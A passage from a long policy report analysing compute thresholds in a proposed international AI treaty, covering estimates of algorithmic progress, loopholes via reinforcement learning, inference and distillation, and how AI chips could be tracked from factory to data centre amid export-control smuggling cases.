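A treaty with the MIRI limit would have prohibited all six runs, while one with Aguirre's limit, which is 1,000 times higher, would have prohibited none. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Its average estimate implies that ten times more compute adds about 0.39 points if methods and data are held fixed. The thousandfold difference between the two limits would then be worth almost 1.2 points, slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

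Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system, and they consider setting the limit too high much worse than setting it too low. They also wanted a buffer in case algorithms improved. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre rely on licensing between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, so their regulators would have to judge individual models in a range that the MIRI draft bans outright.

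The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 is a precedent for a numerical cap of this kind. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues argue that numbers prevent disputes over the meaning of words, but parties can still dispute the measurements. In the 1980s, American officials accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while seismologists argued over how to convert the strength of a tremor into kilotons. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure yields. FLOP estimates made from outside a developer's premises could be disputed in the same way.

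### How better methods erode a fixed line

The IAEA's inspectors also work with a number. The agency's "significant quantity" is the 8 kg of plutonium mentioned earlier, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Some specialists think these amounts are too high. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in 1995 that a skilled designer could build a weapon with about 1 kg of plutonium. Even if they are right, the plutonium figure would fall by a factor of about eight, and physics limits how much further it could fall. The agency has used the same quantities for decades.

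The compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that it fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, the rate that Scher and colleagues use. Ho, Denain and colleagues give a central estimate of sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on how one averages the data. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold.

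If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a tenfold fall takes log 10 ÷ log r years. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁵ FLOP today:

| Yearly reduction | Estimate | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²² FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6× | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 1 year | 3 years |
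| 16× | MIRI, median | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted mean | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The last column matters because the MIRI draft lets anyone do training runs of up to 10²² FLOP without telling the technical body. A treaty body would have years to respond at the slowest rate in the table, but at the fastest, the compute needed for the capability would fall from well above the prohibition threshold to below the reporting threshold in less time than most treaties take to ratify.

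GPT-5, released in August 2025, took roughly 66 times the training compute that the MIRI draft allows. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit by mid-2029. At sixfold a year, they could do so by the end of 2027, and at sixteenfold by early 2027. At sixtyfold, it would have become possible in August 2026.

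### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's post measures catch-up, which is how quickly others can reach an existing capability with less compute. Unlike pioneers, followers know that the capability is possible, may know roughly how it was achieved, and can use the leading model to generate training data. Progress at the frontier is instead how much better the best models would get if nobody used more compute. It is harder to measure because nobody has run the experiments it depends on.

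The estimates also cover different training stages and periods. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked only at pre-training, the first large run, and their data ends in 2023, before developers began to train models to reason at length. MIRI's post covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues used recent models but left out those that learned from a stronger model, because counting only the compute of the final run would make those models look more efficient than they are.

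All the methods rest on limited data. MIRI's post took each level of score on a standard index, found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far, and fitted a line to them. The resulting rates ranged from about 2× a year at one level to 30,000× at another. One critic, commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. When the author removed them, one estimate fell from 60× to 44× and the other stayed at 16×. The critic withdrew that objection, but others remain. Newer models may have been tuned to do well on the tests, and they often spend more compute on each answer, which makes their training look more efficient than it was. The critic still agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress.

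The estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues has a different weakness. It depends on how much extra compute improves a model when nothing else changes, which they could estimate from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Two of the families imply a yearly reduction of four- or fivefold, and the third implies twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range runs from no progress to fiftyfold.

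*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that most of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency between 2017 and 2023 may come from just two changes: the switch to the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) and a better balance between model size and data. Both changes help large training runs more than small ones. In one comparison, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Because developers were scaling up quickly over those years, the growing advantage looked like a steady stream of new inventions.

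If this holds at today's scale, a treaty limit on the size of training runs would also hold back much of what researchers have measured as algorithmic progress, and a violator with a small cluster would gain less from new methods than the yearly averages suggest. But Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³, and they did not themselves test improvements in data or post-training. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason.

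A treaty body would need one rate for abilities that models already have and another for abilities that no model has yet. For existing abilities, the catch-up rate applies, and it is probably well above threefold a year. Progress toward new abilities should be slower, because a violator would have no leading model to copy. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 points a year on their scale, while the frontier has been rising by about 0.55. On those figures, freezing compute without restricting research would cut the pace of progress by a little less than half. At 0.3 points a year, it would take about three and a half years to cross a gap as large as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

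Progress can also come in sudden jumps that an average rate doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years' progress at the threefold rate. Another advance of that size could make a limit obsolete with little warning.

### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

The formula C = 6ND works well when a developer trains a model once on a fixed body of text, but it does not cover reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Much of the compute goes into generating these attempts, whose tokens aren't part of the original data.

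If the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and R1 are taken at face value, turning V3 into R1 took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times the MIRI draft's limit for post-training. This estimate is the difference between two rough figures from different sources, so it is even less certain than they are. However, fine-tuning typically needs less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For DeepSeek-V3, 1% would be 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is under the post-training limit but still high enough to need approval.

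Post-training can improve a model by more than the compute it uses would suggest, and a regulator who looked only at the original training run would miss these gains. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the techniques behind the first reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests as much as a roughly tenfold increase in training compute would have. A separate estimate equates many individual post-training techniques with a 5- to 30-fold increase.

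The MIRI draft includes reinforcement learning in its definition of a training run, and its separate post-training limit is ten times stricter than the main one. The definition still needs to specify that compute used to generate the model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning counts as training. Otherwise, a developer could generate the attempts on one cluster, record that work as ordinary inference, and declare only the compute that a second cluster used to adjust the weights. The declared total could then be far below the real one.

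### More inference per task

A model can often do better if it reasons for longer, as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, or if it makes many attempts and keeps the best. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but only 10²⁴ FLOP in one that compensates with more compute at inference. Ansari also found that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one imposes any obligation on inference.

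This extra inference takes little compute compared with training. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token. If it makes 1,000 separate attempts at a problem and reasons for 100,000 tokens in each, the total is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 1/450,000 of its training compute. A single H100 running at 40% of peak speed could do this in ten hours, and none of the speed limits in the table above would prevent it.

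Some researchers want to count inference compute as well. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that any measure of a model's performance should include it, since developers can trade training compute for inference compute and vice versa. But total inference compute would mostly measure how much a model is used. Our example model would have used as much compute on inference as on training after processing 45 trillion tokens, even if every request were harmless. A limit per task would track the danger more closely, but inspectors would have to know what the task was.

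In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a MIRI researcher and co-author of the draft, is less worried about this route. He accepts that inference could make a model dangerous, in which case a treaty would have to monitor inference too. He adds that if this took a lot of compute, only large clusters could do it, and a treaty would already be monitoring those. His argument does not apply to a model that needs only sixteen chips and a few weeks to become dangerous.

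### Distillation from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability without repeating its training. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the original model's performance on about 3% of its training compute. That model was tiny by current standards, and the most capable systems may not allow a similar reduction in compute.

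The usual estimates of a distilled model's training compute count only its own training, so a developer could stay within a limit by distilling a model whose training exceeded that limit many times over. This matters under the MIRI draft because existing models remain legal to run, including some trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. If distillation took the same 3% of the original model's compute, copying a model trained with 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, well within the limit for a new model.

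The draft reduces the risk by requiring approval for any run above 10²² and limiting these runs to techniques on a whitelist that the Coalition Technical Body maintains. The body could leave distillation off the list or restrict which models may serve as teachers. A distilled model is also unlikely to greatly exceed its teacher. Epoch AI similarly argues that distillation lowers the cost of abilities that someone has already achieved but does not extend what developers can achieve at the largest scale. Distillation therefore does much more to spread existing abilities than to help anyone build the superintelligence that the treaty is meant to prevent.

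Legislators have tried two ways of including distillation in the definition. The preamble to the EU Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data toward a model's total. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. A treaty could adopt a similar rule with a threshold in FLOP instead of dollars, but if a developer denied using a teacher model, it would be hard to prove otherwise from the weights alone.

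### A ban or a first filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that fixed thresholds are therefore "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Much of what makes a model more capable happens outside the large training run, in the data, the fine-tuning and the way people use it. She also doubted that anyone could predict which abilities would appear at which scale.

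In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more modest use of compute thresholds. They argued that training compute correlates with ability, and that a regulator can estimate it before training and check it from outside. No other measure has all these advantages. But they called it an imperfect proxy for risk and recommended it only as an initial filter to select models for closer examination. Tests and risk assessments would then determine what the developer had to do.

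Both sides reject a compute threshold as the sole basis for deciding what is safe, but they disagree about whether it is worth having as a crude filter. Hooker worries that it will miss dangerous models and give governments false confidence, while Heim and Koessler think regulators need an easy way to decide which models to examine first.

Evidence from 2025 supports each of them on one point. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, which is the correlation a filter needs. But individual models can fall far from the line. Ho, Denain and colleagues scored GPT-5 slightly above Grok 4, although GPT-5 took less than a seventh of the compute by the estimates above. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5. The newer estimates of algorithmic progress also strengthen Hooker's case, because a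 threshold that legislators base on two-year-old data may already be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

In a September 2026 review, Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful for initial screening but cannot regulate what happens after training. Heim and Koessler began with a similar view but gave less weight to inference.

A treaty would rely on the compute threshold for more than Heim and Koessler were willing to defend. Under domestic law, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork, whereas under a ban nobody could train that model without an exemption. A dangerous model below the threshold would also be a worse failure for a treaty, because other states may have given up their own projects believing that the threshold protected them.

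The MIRI draft uses compute as both a filter and a prohibition. Inspectors examine the code and data before approving a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs above 10²⁴ are banned. Hooker's criticism applies mainly to the ban, and the only answer to it is a wide margin between the limit and the compute a dangerous system would need. Nobody knows how much that is, so the case for 10²⁴ rests more on caution than on measurement. The limit in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan leaves a margin one-thousandth as large, so it depends much more on the quality of the licensing below it.

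### Who could revise the line

Any limit on training compute will have to be lowered over time unless research stops. Under Article III of the MIRI draft, the technical body proposes changes through its Director-General, and any member of the Executive Council can veto them. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General can change a FLOP limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. The article does not specify whether the Director-General may then issue the same change again.

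A month is fast enough to keep up with gradual progress, because in thirty days the compute needed for a given capability falls by about 9% at the threefold rate and 29% at the sixtyfold rate. The emergency power would also allow a quick response to a sudden invention, provided the technical body heard about it. The draft gives that body one way to find out: it can test the models that developers train with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and see whether they are getting better for the same compute. These tests would not reveal a method that a company or government kept secret.

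Making a change permanent is harder, because either the United States or China could block it alone. The state with the better secret methods would have a reason to do so, because it could build more capable models than its rival under the same limit. A state with a large approved training run under way might also object to a new limit that made the run illegal.

How quickly a threshold can be updated depends on the procedure. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if they extend the period. In California, a state agency recommends updates each year, but the legislature has to pass them. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok agents to its lists after the Salisbury attack of March 2018, and the new entries took effect 27 months later, in June 2020. In that time,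 the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall almost twelvefold even at the threefold annual rate.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offers a better model. Its parties can tighten its schedule of reductions by a two-thirds majority, and the new figures bind every party six months after formal notice, without another ratification. An AI treaty could likewise start with a limit that falls by a fixed factor every year unless the council votes to stop it. Under the MIRI draft a veto would keep the limit high, but here it would block a vote to stop the reductions. The schedule would have to start from a guess about the rate of progress, and threefold a year would be too low if MIRI's estimates are right.

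Even a perfect procedure for lowering the prohibition threshold would eventually bring it down to the reporting threshold. The MIRI draft sets the prohibition threshold 100 times higher, so the two would meet in a little over four years if it had to fall threefold a year, or in 20 months if it had to fall sixteenfold a year. The technical body would then have to lower the reporting threshold too, and monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Barnett thinks compute controls would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so he and his MIRI colleagues want the treaty to restrict research as well as hardware.

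## Tracking AI chips from factory to cluster

Every limit on training depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. This is realistic for new chips, because very few companies can make them and several parties handle each chip before it reaches a cluster. The millions of chips already sold are harder to trace. American export controls are the closest thing to a trial of chip tracking, and under them chips have often been in a different country from the one listed in their paperwork.

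### Where inspectors could count

The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits on silicon wafers with light of very short wavelength. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this concentration would let a treaty body follow each new chip from fabrication to installation.

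| Stage | Main companies | What inspectors could count | How chips could escape the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | EUV machines sold, moved and in service | older machines can also make AI chips, though less efficiently |
| Fabrication | TSMC | wafers, working dies and defective dies | a front company places the order |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | HBM stacks sent to each packager | old stockpiles, or memory from new producers |
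| Packaging and testing | TSMC and contractors | finished chips and their serial numbers | a packager under-reports its output |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Super Micro and others | chips in each server | someone diverts complete servers |
| Shipment | distributors and freight firms | sealed servers at departure and arrival | the goods never go to the country on the invoice |
| Installation | data-centre operators | chips in each rack | dummy servers replace real ones |
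| Resale and scrapping | brokers and recyclers | transfers and destroyed chips | an owner reports working chips as broken |

The totals at different stages have to agree, so a company that falsifies its figures will usually contradict another company's records. An H100, for example, contains five working stacks of HBM. If memory makers deliver five million stacks for H100s, about a million finished chips should appear in the packagers' records. If only 900,000 appear, inspectors have to find either 100,000 chips or half a million stacks of memory. IAEA inspectors similarly compare what enters and leaves a nuclear plant, but they must allow for measurement error in bulk material, whereas chips can be counted individually.

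Defects are the main source of uncertainty at the factory. A wafer has room for about 60 H100-sized dies (the individual pieces of silicon), and some never work. Suppose a manufacturer made ten million chips a year and falsely recorded 1% of them as defective. The missing 100,000 could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. Whoever took them would still need packaging and memory, so inspectors who monitored die fabrication, packaging and memory production would have a good chance of noticing.

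A manufacturer may also count its chips correctly but be wrong about who is buying them. In 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from Huawei, which American rules bar from using TSMC, and found a TSMC die inside. The order had apparently come through another Chinese company, so TSMC would have recorded every die, but under the wrong customer's name. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that officials believed TSMC had made more than two million such dies.

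The US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, responded with *Implementation of additional due diligence measures for advanced computing integrated circuits* (2025), a rule on the checks that chip factories and packaging firms must make. The agency tightened the rule in November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), these firms now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the designer has "approved" or "authorised" status. A treaty could begin its records at the same point, by forbidding factories to make AI chips for any designer not vetted under its terms.

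Inspections at TSMC would be complicated because Taiwan could not easily join a treaty led partly by Beijing. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is outside the NPT but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Negotiators would still have to decide whether Chinese inspectors could enter factories that hold the designs of most of the world's leading processors.

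### What a registry would record

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations, and six include production tracking. Only two would cap chip production. A useful registry entry would list at least the chip's serial number, model, speed, owner, operator, building and cluster, along with a dated history of transfers and repairs. Because many companies rent chips, the operator's records would also have to identify large customers.

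Under the MIRI draft, the Coalition Technical Body has a division for chip tracking and manufacturing safeguards, and the United States and China also make their own checks. The simplest arrangement would follow nuclear accounting. Owners would report to their government, the government would report to the technical body, and inspectors would check the reports against what they find on site.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an owner declares 10,000 chips at a site and 100 are missing, a random sample of 300 entries will include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. If only 16 were missing, inspectors would have to check about 1,700 entries to have the same chance of finding one. They should not rely on labels, which people can move. The H100 and some other recent chips contain a secret key from the factory that can sign a random number the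 inspector provides. But the inspector has to connect directly to the machine, or a chip somewhere else could sign the number.

A rival with access to a complete registry would also know which buildings to attack. To limit what it reveals, a state could give the technical body a cryptographic fingerprint of its list and then disclose only the entries that inspectors pick at random. The fingerprint would expose any later change to the list.

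The registry's staff would have to process many reports of broken chips. When Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted training 148 times in 54 days. Not every fault destroys a chip, but even if only 1% of the world's stock failed outright each year, owners would write off about 200,000 chips. Owners could easily remove working chips from the registry by reporting them as broken, unless someone inspected the chips before they went to a recycler.

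### The chips already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Its catalogue of large data centres covers about 15% of the total, or three million chips, so more than 12 million others have a publicly known owner but no publicly known building. Of the 4.5 million without a specific owner, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown holders. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

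Epoch was looking only for large facilities and had only public sources. Governments could compel owners to declare their chips, then check the declarations against sales records, customs data and electricity bills. That should locate most of the stock, but it depends on honest declarations. A million missing H100s would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000, each able to complete a training run at the MIRI draft's prohibition threshold in three days.

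Scher and colleagues argue against ignoring old chips, even though faster new ones will soon make up most of the world's computing power. They say the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, whatever their share of the total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would reassure anyone, since China would assume that the United States was hiding chips, and vice versa.

### The sixteen-chip rule

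The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any "covered chip cluster", which means a set of AI chips with a higher combined speed than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if connections of more than 25 gigabits per second link their machines, or if their owner networks them to work together. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that almost no private individual would reach but that was low enough to make prohibited training on smaller clusters impractically slow.

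Sixteen chips are slow enough that training a new model to the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about five years at 40% of peak speed. The lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training gives much less protection, because the same chips could pass it in six months without any inspector present.

The rule would apply to smaller buyers than the price of the hardware suggests. An ordinary server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips is faster than sixteen H100s, so a university department that bought one would need to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft also covers other hardware that could be used for AI. Between 50 and 100 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards would reach the limit by the draft's measure of speed, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. A large gaming café could have that many, and Epoch's count does not include gaming cards.

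If each of the 20.2 million chips counts as one H100, they could form up to 1.26 million clusters of 16. The IAEA applies safeguards at roughly 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations with about 280 inspectors. At that ratio, 1.26 million clusters would require about 270,000 inspectors. The owner of 10,000 H100s could also fall outside the definition by spreading them over 625 buildings, as long as the buildings were not linked.

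The draft avoids most of this burden by moving chips into large facilities:

| Average facility | Number of facilities | Inspectors at the IAEA's ratio | Inspectors if one is always present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips | 1,262,500 | about 270,000 | about 6.3 million |
| 1,000 chips | 20,200 | about 4,400 | about 101,000 |
| 10,000 chips | 2,020 | about 440 | about 10,100 |
| 100,000 chips | 202 | about 44 | about 1,010 |

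The last column assumes five employees for each post staffed around the clock. It is probably the better guide at first, because the draft gives inspectors continuing physical access until remote checks are reliable. Ten thousand inspectors would be an enormous staff by the IAEA's standards, but they would cost little compared with the chips. The rule therefore looks feasible only if owners of small clusters give them up or move them, so that inspectors don't have to visit them where they are.

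### How chips escape export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, so smugglers have had four years to find gaps between the factory and the data centre. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. It also mentions a November 2025 case in which prosecutors alleged shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. These are accusations, but they show how prosecutors believe the trade works.

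*US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (Anews, 2026) describes an indictment alleging that smugglers used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from genuine Nvidia servers to dummy machines. An inspector who checked the registry against labels alone would have concluded that every server was in place while the real ones were on their way to China.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. Senator Mike Rounds' office, quoted in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, counts at least eight smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each. His bill, which the Senate passed in 2026, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. American authorities have reportedly hidden trackers in some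 shipments (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026).

Sales records can give a false picture of where chips are used, even when nobody breaks the law. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only 1% of the chips were used there, according to 2025 statistics in Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Most chips that companies buy through Singapore go directly to another country. Singapore's government says it tracks how data centres in the country use their chips. A treaty registry would need that kind of record in every country, updated whenever a chip moves.

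A single visit may not establish whether a company is diverting chips. The same report mentions a US check in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The US government put the company on its trade blacklist only in November 2026, over alleged diversion to China, which Megaspeed denies. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reported that authorities had by then been investigating for more than two years.

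Export controls are a hard test for chip tracking because the destination country wants the chips to arrive. If China joined a treaty, its customs officers would be looking for the same smugglers as American officers, unless the Chinese government was the buyer. In that case, the registry would face roughly the same obstacles as American investigators do now, but it would have a right to inspect.

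### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one elsewhere. Southeast Asian data centres grew quickly by renting to such companies, and the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Nikkei Asia, cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). A registry could list the location of every rented chip correctly and still give a misleading picture of who was training models on them.

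The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, which A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) summarises. Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American-owned company and the exporter reports monthly. They also need one for any data centre worldwide if they know it will give companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The limit applies to the combined total for linked data centres, and companies cannot avoid it by renting through an intermediary.

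The rule also covers changes after delivery. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can require a new authorisation if the operator starts renting them to restricted customers. Exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and an operator's refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. A treaty body would need similar continuing duties, since an operator with a clean record at installation could still take on restricted customers later.

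The American limit is loose by the standards of a treaty. Twelve million units equal about 758 H100s, or 47 times the MIRI draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster. A company renting that many could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 38 days without triggering the rule. The limit is reasonable for Washington, which wants to slow large Chinese projects and leave small customers alone, but in a treaty built on the MIRI thresholds it would miss prohibited training runs.

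It is also uncertain how well the rule will hold up in court. The bureau used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and it had supported a bill that would have given it explicit authority. It now maintains that renting controlled chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Treaty drafters could avoid this dispute by covering both the sale and the use of chips from the start.

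The exemption for American-owned companies also encourages chip ownership to concentrate in fewer companies, a side effect that a treaty body might welcome. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, an adviser to AI companies said that telecoms firms and research institutes that want their own chips will find it harder to get them, while those renting from American cloud providers will notice less. But China would hardly accept a treaty that concentrated chips in American companies. Host governments are also starting to collect data. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

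### Chips that report where they are

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than 300 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A server in Kuala Lumpur could use such a reply to show that the chip is not in China. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up.

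The method is much better at telling countries apart than buildings, though it would not distinguish a chip in Kuala Lumpur from one in Singapore. It also would not show whether 10,000 chips were in one hall or spread across 625 offices. It would fail if someone extracted a chip's key and put it in another device nearby. If a chip stays offline, inspectors get no reply, but they know which chip to ask about.

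Congress has been weakening and reviving a requirement of this kind since May 2025. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the Chip Security Act as introduced, which would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days of becoming law. Under another draft, filed in the US House of Representatives, periodic audits and company certifications counted as security mechanisms, as did timed replies. An August 2025 amendment called for a mechanism "that permits location verification" within a year (US House of Representatives, 2025).

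The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. It did not require companies to install tracking technology or remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), and it allowed some existing business practices to count as security mechanisms. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to put the act and two other chip bills into the annual defence package, which Congress had yet to pass (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). The final requirements for chips will depend on which of these definitions of a security mechanism Congress adopts.

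Even the strictest version would cover only American exports, while a treaty would also need to cover chips in the United States. It would also do little about the existing stock. Some older chips might get the function through a software update, but Scher and colleagues note that an owner with something to hide could decline to install it. Location checks could make a registry cheaper to maintain, but inspectors would first have to find and record the chips in person.

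### Chinese production

China is building a second supply chain that ASML and TSMC do not control. ASML is not allowed to sell EUV machines to China, but Chinese factories make AI processors on older equipment, which takes more steps and produces more defects. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each has about 0.8 times the raw speed of an H100, so the planned output would equal about 480,000 H100s in raw speed.

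That is between 2 and 3% of the existing world stock if each chip in the stock counts as one H100, and fewer chips than Washington was willing to let China import. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200, if applicants met certain conditions. Between December 2025 and May 2026, Washington approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data in Head Topics. These chips may not all have been delivered, and Nvidia later said it had stopped selling licensed H200s to China. Still, for now, foreign chips matter more to China's computing capacity than a comparison of factories would suggest.

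But Huawei's planned output is large for a treaty. It would fill 48 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents, and one such cluster is enough to break the rules within days. The HBM count described above would not cover these chips if their memory were also Chinese. Memory has been a bottleneck for Huawei, which relied on stockpiled foreign memory, but according to press reports, CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, aimed to start producing HBM in 2026.

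Other countries still have some leverage over China through chipmaking equipment. Eastland reports that ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, all of it from machines less advanced than EUV. The Match Act, one of the bills in the defence package, would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Ending these sales would slow new factories but not close existing ones, and it would give China more reason to replace foreign machines with its own. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, though it had not yet produced working chips.

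Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because the plant would be too large and complex. A more likely problem is a known factory that makes more chips than it reports. Inspectors would get less help from foreign suppliers' records in China than in Taiwan, so they would have to count wafers, defective dies and memory inside the plants of Huawei's suppliers. If China allowed that, the treaty body could include its factories in the same accounts as TSMC's. Without such access, the body could still track most of the world's new chips, but it would have to rely on China's own reports for enough chips to fill dozens of prohibited clusters each year.

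## Verifying what a declared cluster is computing

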